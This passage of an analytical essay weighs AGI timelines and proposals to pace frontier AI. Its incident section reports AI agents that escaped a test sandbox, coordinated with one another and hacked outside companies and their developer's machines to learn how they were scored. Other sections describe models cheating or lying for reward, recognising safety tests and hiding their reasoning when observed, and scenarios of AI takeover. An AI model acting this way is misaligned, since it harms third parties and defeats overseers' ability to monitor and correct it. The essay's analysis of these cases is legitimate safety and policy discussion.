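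AMI Labs builds on an architecture called JEPA, which Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* contrasts with models that try to reconstruct every detail of a scene. In a simple version, an encoder E turns the present scene x and the later scene y into lists of numbers that describe them abstractly. A predictor P gets the encoded present and an action a, and training reduces the error

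‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The model can therefore predict that a car will turn left without predicting how every leaf behind it will move. It can plan by predicting the results of different actions and choosing the action whose result is closest to its goal. E could make the error zero by describing every scene identically, so designers have to prevent that.

LeCun's latest argument is that AI still can't drive anywhere without help, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours. He made it on 22 November 2026, after Elon Musk greeted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the arrival of superintelligence, and added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do untrained, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). People replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars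 already carry paying passengers. The first reply partly supports his point, because he is arguing that AI lacks the general understanding of the physical world that a teenager brings to the first driving lesson.

Models that simulate the world have improved but remain unreliable. Google's Genie 4 generates interactive scenes with sound and dialogue, but after a few minutes objects start to change or vanish, according to TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*. This fits LeCun's view that generating every detail is the wrong approach, but it doesn't show that his own approach is better. He gave no date for AMI Labs' first world model when the company launched.

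The bigger problem for LeCun's argument is that most of the forecasts define AGI by intellectual work, so a system could qualify even if it were very bad at loading a dishwasher. His argument therefore also requires that good intellectual work depend on physical understanding. That is plausible for some engineering and laboratory science, but the recent results in mathematics suggest it is false in general.

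Those results also rebut the argument about compounding errors, at least where something can catch the errors. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. A system whose errors simply accumulated could not have produced it. LeCun still holds his central claim, though when AMI Labs launched in March, it presented world models as complementary to language models, which is milder than calling language models a dead end.

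### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, did much to develop reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models imitate what people have said and have no goal in the world against which to check whether they are right. In his view, a language model in use, unlike a squirrel, does not learn from what happens to it.

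Part of this argument is out of date. Developers now do a great deal of reinforcement learning on top of imitation, especially in coding and mathematics, where a program can assign the reward automatically. So today's models do learn from the consequences of their actions during training. But training mostly stops before release, so an agent that makes a mistake at a customer's firm won't learn from it unless somebody saves a note for it to read later. Such notes help, but it is an open question whether they can substitute for years of learning on the job.

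Sutton disagrees with some other critics of language models about how much should be built into AI systems. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that take advantage of more computing power keep outperforming methods that build in human knowledge. Gary Marcus, by contrast, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks need something built in.

### Symbols and reliability

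Marcus wants hybrid or "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules like those in ordinary computer programs. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. He now says the companies have got past it by taking his advice. In an interview on 7 November 2026, reported in Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), he said that since late 2023 they have all been surrounding their models with traditional programming and that nobody wants to admit it.

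He has some evidence for this. In March, Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of code from its programming assistant, Claude Code, without the model itself. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. But Infobae also describes how this differs from older symbolic AI. The expert systems of the 1980s stored a specialist's knowledge as rules, whereas in Claude Code the knowledge is in the neural network and the rules manage permissions, tools and memory. Calling Claude Code neurosymbolic is fair, but the term then covers almost any software that uses a language model.

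OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts AI into unfamiliar game-like environments, and 99% with different software around the model. While playing, it wrote itself compact symbolic notes about how each environment worked. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and found the notes "extraordinarily vindicating". He thought the key question was how robust the ability was, and he expected plenty of failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

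This change is real, and it weakens the case that AGI is distant. If models lacked symbolic reasoning and now have some of it, they have partly gained one of the abilities they were missing. Marcus's remaining argument is mostly about reliability.

Marcus (2026) responded in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, two days after the result was announced. He called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He argued that a gifted mathematician had guided Claude for months, and that the work relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics built up over years by people. Nothing similar, he said, exists for medicine or business. Marcus compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, a success that didn't generalise to much else.

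The point about verification is good, and Kapoor and colleagues make it independently. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers legal questions. Alpöge steered the approach, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz reported. Limits like the need for a human guide have also been shrinking.

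There is good recent evidence that AI models' reliability still lags behind their ability. Mowshowitz, who takes short timelines seriously, wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, on his blog thezvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is good at pleasing an AI grader in ways that may not match the user's intent. Epoch AI found similar failings when it tried leading models on its own staff's work. An AI like this could speed up research in areas where answers can be checked and still be a poor replacement for an office manager. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

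Marcus (2026) also makes a financial argument in *The great Generative AI unraveling*. He says that training costs keep rising while competition pushes prices down, and that even if reliability improves, it may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions that investors are spending. This could affect when AGI arrives because the scaling laws predict progress only while computing power keeps growing, and investors have to pay for that growth. A crash could delay AGI by years even without a technical barrier. However, Marcus has been warning since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, and the models have improved enormously since then.

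### Who benefits from the belief that AGI is near

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York that studies the power of technology companies, is concerned less with when AGI will arrive than with the effects of predicting it. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* describes AGI as the argument to end all arguments. If a technology is about to cure diseases and solve climate change, it outranks every other goal, and anyone who wants to slow it down for the sake of workers or local electricity bills looks short-sighted. Because the definition of AGI is so loose, companies can go on promising it for years. In the meantime, they attract investment and public support, and governments treat them as the experts on how to regulate their own product.

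In a related argument, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence* that the broader term "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, and traces how people have used the idea to allocate resources. Marcus similarly says that companies hide their hybrid designs partly because a simple story makes it easier to raise money.

Much of this is persuasive as an account of incentives. A company that is spending billions on computing power has good reason to want people to think the reward is close. But a motive for making a claim doesn't make it false, and the evidence for it still has to be checked. The theory also explains predictions of abundance, which may well attract investors, better than it explains warnings of extinction. LeCun, who thinks those warnings are deluded, called them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine",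 according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

The strongest reply accepts AI Now's worry about power and argues that near-term AGI would make it more pressing. If AGI is a few years away, a handful of companies may soon own something that can do most intellectual work, which would give them far more power over workers and governments than they have today. Dismissing the possibility leaves the planning to those companies and their allies. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* makes a version of this case, quoting Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who wrote that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. Achiam's employer has an obvious interest in the subject, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Antitrust enforcement and public oversight of computing power would matter more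 if AGI were near, but campaigners who treat AGI purely as a sales pitch can't make that argument for them.

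## The case for slowing frontier development now

In 2023 an open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, but Dario Amodei and Sam Altman did not, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. By September 2026 both were saying that frontier development had to slow. People who expect AGI soon and want to slow down still disagree about how far to go. A pause would stop frontier capabilities from improving for a time, pacing would only slow that improvement, and a ban would permanently outlaw some kinds of AI.

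### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they did this to score higher on their hacking test. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. By the end, agents had also taken over the OpenAI computers running the test.

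Nobody was hurt and the damage was minor. People who find the incident alarming are worried about what better models could do. OpenAI had built a barrier to contain the agents, but they hacked past it and attacked companies that nobody had asked them to attack. In this case, at least, the models' ability to break out had grown faster than OpenAI's ability to contain them.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said such events had so far caused "very small-scale harms", but that much more powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks might do irreversible harm, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, the main differences being that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely.

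Mowshowitz acknowledges on thezvi (2026) that many people probably doubt it would be hard to recover from a similar incident with far better models. He lists several ways it could end well, for example that the AI might get its reward and not try to control anything else, or that people might notice in time. The agents had also been given hacking as their task, so the incident is weaker evidence about how they would behave in ordinary office work. But Amodei says that similar, milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

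Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". OpenAI paused its own testing while it improved the isolation, and he said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt to the new capabilities, according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026).

### An option to slow, then a plan

A week after the disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, but Altman did not. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and someone who thought AGI was probably ten years away could have signed. They argued that companies may be close to automating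 AI research, that nobody knows how much this will speed up progress, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (quoted in Shivam, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei went further and argued that companies should slow down now. Under his proposal, they would still train models, but they would take enough time to align and safeguard each one and let outside evaluators confirm that they had.

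His two reasons are the recent acceleration and the Hugging Face incident. The incident showed that a swarm of agents could be badly misaligned, and the acceleration means that swarms with the same fault may soon be much more capable. He therefore fears that a swarm could take over the internet.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. This argument is persuasive for alignment experiments, but not for everything else on his list. Companies could have started building security against theft, and governments could have started training inspectors, without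 waiting for a model that misbehaved. If they had done more of this in 2023, they might need less of a slowdown now.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
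2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. That step matters for the other two because a company is unlikely to honour an agreement to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are cheating. Financial Express (2026) reports that Anthropic's evaluators would get laptops, workspaces and the right to publish important findings, although the company could remove legally protected, confidential or commercially sensitive information.

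For the second step, Amodei suggests safety checkpoints. For instance, if a model became able to escape common security measures, its developer could not make it more capable until it had shown that the model was unlikely to break out. He also suggests limits on computing power or on the use of AI in AI research, but admits that companies could get round these more easily. For the third step, he describes four possible agreements, from easiest to hardest: banning specific uses such as help with biological weapons, requiring tests before release, limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement, and substantially slowing all frontier development, which he doesn't expect soon.

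Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work. Musk said Amodei was right, but that research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would do little about either of Amodei's concerns, since both arise inside the laboratory, before release.

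*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation. The most novel is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, under which companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

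Altman and Brockman published a different idea the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, and society could raise the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, though nobody knows which score is dangerous. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause".

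### Christiano's argument for slowing early

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots to behave as people want. He later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

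His numbers come from the lectures and from an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, and they have different conditions attached.

| Event | Period | Christiano's estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | No exact period | About 50% | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
| Superintelligence | One year | About 1 in 3 | Development doesn't slow |
| Loss of control | One year | Closer to 10% than to 1% | None stated |
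| Loss of control | One year | Significantly above 10% | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |

Christiano hopes the true chance of a takeover is much lower than 50%, because he doesn't expect developers to take the fastest possible route. But he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He also says any such number is a subjective opinion, since there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to calculate it from.

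The estimates are fairly consistent with each other. Suppose that losing control within a year requires superintelligence, and that superintelligence built in a hurry leads to loss of control half the time. If superintelligence has a 1/3 chance of arriving within a year, the chance of losing control in that year is 1/3 × 1/2, or about 17%. Someone who made the same assumptions but gave superintelligence only a 5% chance of arriving would get 2.5%. Much of the disagreement about next year's risk could therefore be about how fast AI is improving rather than how dangerous superintelligence would be.

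Christiano expects AI to advance quickly because AI research resembles mathematics, where he says AI made more progress during October than people had made in the previous decade. Machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power for experiments, but companies are investing far more in automating it. He sees no evidence that progress will slow by itself within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He expects AI to be dangerous because training produces models that seek high scores, sometimes by cheating or lying. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly instead.

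Christiano thinks weak security would make it very difficult for companies to carry on until a model looks dangerous and stop then. By the time a company stops, the dangerous model already exists, and someone may steal it or the techniques for building it. If the thief is less careful, the company faces a reckless competitor with equally good technology and has strong reasons to start again. So Christiano would probably slow development now, until companies have the security, governance and risk management that would let them stop later.

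In an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez (2026) gives another reason why stopping late would be harder. Rodriguez says that a company that pauses for a month today lets its competitors get about a month ahead. Once a competitor's AI can do all of its research, the same pause might put the company behind by several months' worth of progress. An industry-wide pause would remove this problem because no company would get ahead, but neither pausing nor slowing down would protect models from theft unless companies used the time to improve their security.

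### Checkpoints, a pause or a ban

Rodriguez compares a checkpoint to a rule that builders must prove a skyscraper is safe before adding more floors. A checkpoint delays a company for as long as the problem takes to fix, which might be no time at all. But checkpoints depend on tests that can show whether a model is safe, and they usually take effect only once a nearly dangerous model exists. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would take effect earlier, but engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of chips.

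Companies could also limit how fast they advance. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress Into Their Responsible Scaling Policies?* proposes that each company work out how fast it can safely advance and promise not to go faster, unless keeping the promise would leave it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception is understandable, but it means one reckless company could release all the others from their promises.

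The AI Futures Project wants more than any of this. Lifland and colleagues would ideally like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their earlier plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but *How to pace the US frontier* says it may be better to start domestically. It defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability, which would make a pause an extreme form of pacing.

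Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can make AI safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would address the first objection but not the other two. Mowshowitz also thinks that Amodei hasn't explained why he believes developers can make AI safe, or how he would find out if they couldn't.

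Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by writing, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). People who favour a permanent ban have to believe that more time for safety research wouldn't solve the problem, or that nobody should take the risk of finding out. OpenAI's proposal is closer to a permanent ban than its tone suggests, because Altman and Brockman also want a ceiling on capability, though one that can rise. Their reason is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

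### What the extra time would buy

Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. He would use the time to run AI companies more carefully and to work on alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and testing, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. People outside the companies could also use the time, and Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, mentions better security around biology laboratories.

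Extra time is most likely to produce results in security. During its delay, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Some of this improvement came from reassigning staff, which a company could do without a delay, but the delay probably made the engineers easier to spare.

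Nobody knows how much an extra year would help testing and alignment. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra recognised safety tests as tests about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Better tests might take a few months to develop, or models might keep learning to recognise them. The Alignment Research Center is working on a fallback in case today's alignment methods fail completely. Christiano, who leads the center, puts the fallback's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%.

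The amount of time gained also depends on how near the danger is. Suppose that AI would reach a critical level in T years at today's pace, and that everyone slows to a fraction f of that pace. The extra time is

T/f − T

Halving the pace of development delays a critical level of capability by five years if that level is five years away, but by only one year if it is one year away. To gain two years when it is one year away, developers would have to cut the pace to a third. A nearer date therefore makes extra time more valuable but also harder to get, so people who expect the critical level very soon have good reason to prefer a pause to a modest slowdown.

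The steps that companies have taken so far are small by this standard. Anthropic's six-week delay is about a ninth of a year, and its smaller-scale research has continued during it. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but *The Indian Express* reported that the training pause on Astra lasted only a little more than two weeks. If four more generations of models separate today's AI from the critical level, a 90-day waiting period after each would add at most about a year, and Anthropic's 14-day period would add at most eight weeks. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could continue doing research during each wait.

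### What depends on the date

Some of these proposals would make sense even if AGI were decades away, while others would be hard to justify.

| Proposal | What has to be true for it to make sense |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators and better isolation of models | Failures like the Hugging Face incident already happen |
| International tools for slowing later | AI research may accelerate dangerously at some point |
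| Safety checkpoints | Tests can show when a model is dangerous and when its safeguards are adequate |
| A wait before new models do AI research | New models already speed up AI research substantially |
| An industry-wide pause now | There is a serious chance of disaster within a few years |
| A permanent ban on superintelligence | People couldn't control it, or the attempt isn't worth the risk |

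The Hugging Face incident is enough to justify the first proposal. It also shows that checkpoints could matter long before AGI, since a model can be dangerously good at hacking and still be poor at much ordinary work. The case for a permanent ban doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, although an early arrival would leave less time to pass the law.

The case for an immediate pause is the most sensitive to timing. If superintelligence were 20 years away, Amodei's objection to slowing in 2023 would apply again, because researchers would spend the extra time on models very different from the dangerous ones. Christiano's argument about theft also depends partly on the date. Companies should start improving their security now whatever the date, because it takes a long time. But slowing development until security is ready makes sense only if models whose theft would be disastrous are likely to arrive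 before then.

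## The case against slowing even if AGI is near

A government could accept that AGI is two years away and conclude that it should speed up. If AGI will bring military power and cures for disease, being first is more valuable when AGI is near, and a delay postpones benefits that would otherwise come soon. Other opponents of a slowdown worry less about lost time than about who would decide how fast development goes.

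### The race with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument from rivalry in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible, and that it would soon automate AI research and lead to superintelligence. A country with superintelligence could then fit decades of military research into a few years. He thought a lead of a year or two might be enough to give a country the kind of advantage the coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War, when its better technology let it rout a large Iraqi army with few losses. If he is right, a country that slows down and loses its lead may never regain it.

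President Trump told reporters "Whoever wins AI, wins" on the weekend that Amodei called for a slowdown, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate AI. The administration had taken this line all year. In February it rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In June Trump signed an order letting the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees. Newsday reported that he had postponed an earlier ceremony because he feared a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. In early October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping,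 according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

A near date strengthens this argument. The country that is ahead today will probably still be ahead in two years, and two years is very little time to negotiate a treaty. A country that slows down alone can also gain only as much time as it has lead. Suppose it is L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of its rival's pace. The rival catches up after

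L / (1 − f)

months. With a six-month lead and half the pace, that takes 12 months, in which the leader makes six months' worth of progress, so it has gained six months. At a quarter of the pace, the rival catches up after eight months and the leader has again gained six. In practice the gain could be larger, because a follower that copies the leader slows down when the leader does.

Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States should get ahead is compatible with pausing once it is ahead. He wanted a large lead partly so that the country could give up some of it to work on safety at the critical moment.

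The argument also depends on keeping the models secret. Aschenbrenner complained that security at the AI companies was so poor that they were practically handing their secrets to China, and Lifland and colleagues still think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, faster American progress also speeds up Chinese progress, and racing mainly brings forward the date when both countries have dangerous AI. A country also gains nothing by being first to build an AI that it can't control. Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027.

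### When both sides lose by racing

Even without theft, two countries can each act sensibly and end up worse off than if both had held back. Suppose AGI is worth 100 points if it goes well. The United States and China split the points equally if both race or both hold back. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing, and its probability is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Each country's expected payoff is its share multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

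| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | US 45, China 45 | US 8, China 72 |
| **US races** | US 72, China 8 | US 30, China 30 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does, getting 72 points instead of 45 if China restrains itself and 30 instead of 8 if China races. China is in the same position, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 30, although both would get 45 if they restrained themselves.

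Mutual restraint becomes stable if the payoff from racing alone falls from 72 to below 45, because then neither country gains by racing while the other holds back. This could happen if a single racer were more than 50% likely to cause a catastrophe. Inspections could also make restraint stable. If a country is caught cheating early, its rival starts racing too and the cheater gets 30 instead of 72, so cheating leaves a country worse off on average when the chance of being caught early is above about 64%. In both cases, though, each country would still race if it expected the other to, so they would need some reason to trust each other at the start.

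Theft could make restraint the better choice whatever the other country did. If rivals could copy a leader's models so easily that racing alone earned 55 points instead of 90, with 45 going to the other side, the racer would expect 44 points and the restrained country 36. Good security removes this reason for restraint by making a lead worth having, but Christiano argues that companies also need it to stop safely.

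Trump wrote that AI taking over the world is a "HOAX", according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. His position makes sense if every risk in the example is zero. Both countries then get 50 whether they both race or both hold back, and racing protects each of them from ending up with 10, so someone who is sure there is no risk of catastrophe should race. Much of the disagreement about China is about that risk, and the Chinese government may share Trump's view of it, since *The New Republic* reports that Beijing recently dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings.

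AI companies face similar incentives. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. A company can slow down by itself, as Sacks says, but it would probably lose customers and researchers to its rivals, and the companies plan for this. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones.

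### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from ageing and disease. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, even a short delay would mean millions more people die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularise the idea that AI could cause human extinction, has calculated how much risk saving those lives would justify. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

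His simplest calculation starts from a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, roughly the world average. He assumes that superintelligent medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If building superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

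(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. So if the only choices were to build it now or never, a person who wanted to live as long as possible should accept a 90% risk of extinction.

People can also wait for it to become safer. Bostrom supposes that the risk starts at p₀ and falls steadily as safety research advances, so that after t years it is

P(t) = p₀e^(−rt)

Each year of waiting reduces the risk at launch, but some people die before they can benefit. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Bostrom solves for the best waiting time. The same equation also gives the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

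(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The results depend heavily on how fast safety improves.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is at or below | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

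If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best policy is to wait eight months and then accept a 19% chance that everyone dies. Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and safety research progresses fairly slowly. Fast research soon removes the need to wait, while very slow research reduces the risk too little to justify waiting.

Bostrom's results depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure. In his scenario where superintelligence adds only 20 years to life, the acceptable risk in the build-now-or-never choice drops from 97% to 33%. Using 60 years instead of 1,400 in the timing formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about 11 years and lowers the risk at launch to about 6%. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about clinical trials therefore counts against Bostrom's conclusion, because if new treatments take decades to reach patients however clever the AI is, a delay in building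 it causes fewer deaths.

The best launch date also depends on how people value future years. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's basic model favours launching immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait is 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again. If extra years of life gradually become less valuable as well, the best wait is 4.4 years. All of these assumptions are reasonable, so a government could defend almost any date by choosing among them.

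The most controversial assumption in Bostrom's new paper is that only people alive today count. Human extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and if their lives matter, avoiding it is worth a much longer wait. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified on that basis if they made extinction less likely. He deliberately leaves this view out of the new paper and says the analysis doesn't imply any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still calls the accelerationist position he sees in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who cared only about their own survival should accept higher ones. This difference is a good reason not to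 leave the decision to whoever runs the leading company.

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study a system capable of AGI, so he would move quickly until such a system exists, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He prefers that the leading developer use its own lead to pause, because this needs no new regulator and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

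He warns that a pause that comes too early could make people less willing to pause when it matters. If governments exempt national security, development may move into military programmes with less oversight. And if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance extremely fast once the pause ends. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but his own plan also has a weakness. It assumes that a finished system is fairly safe before it is deployed, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

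To estimate the economic cost of delay, suppose better AI would raise growth from 2% to 5% a year. A one-year delay would then leave output in every later year about 3% below what it would otherwise have been. That is a lot of money, but if output were all that mattered, it would still be worth paying to reduce the chance of a permanent catastrophe by more than about three percentage points. Slowing frontier development also wouldn't take away the AI people already have. Rodriguez thinks today's models alone could transform science and medicine, and businesses could keep finding uses for them during a pause.

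### Rules that favour the largest companies

Safety rules can protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. A large developer can afford permanent evaluators, secure buildings and a legal department that a new competitor may not be able to pay for. If the government also limits how fast developers may advance, whoever is ahead when the limit takes effect may stay ahead.

A ban could concentrate power even more. Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, raised this problem in response to a public statement in October 2025 that called for banning superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. Scientists could hardly agree on that without studying something close to superintelligence, so somebody would need permission to build it. Ball expected the permission to go to a body controlled by governments, and thought that such a monopoly could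 itself be extremely dangerous.

A ban limited to recursive self-improvement would raise the same question of who gets an exemption, and would also be hard to define. Jensen Huang of Nvidia regards recursive self-improvement as a combination of familiar methods, such as reinforcement learning and training on synthetic data, according to Soha's *Jensen Huang bác bỏ thuyết tận thế*. In his view, engineers who use AI to improve algorithms are doing what engineers do on any production line. If so, a regulator would have to decide how much help from AI is too much, and companies would have strong reasons to dispute the limit. Amodei's proposed waiting period partly avoids this problem, because it restricts when companies may use a new model for research and doesn't require anyone to determine when self-improvement has begun.

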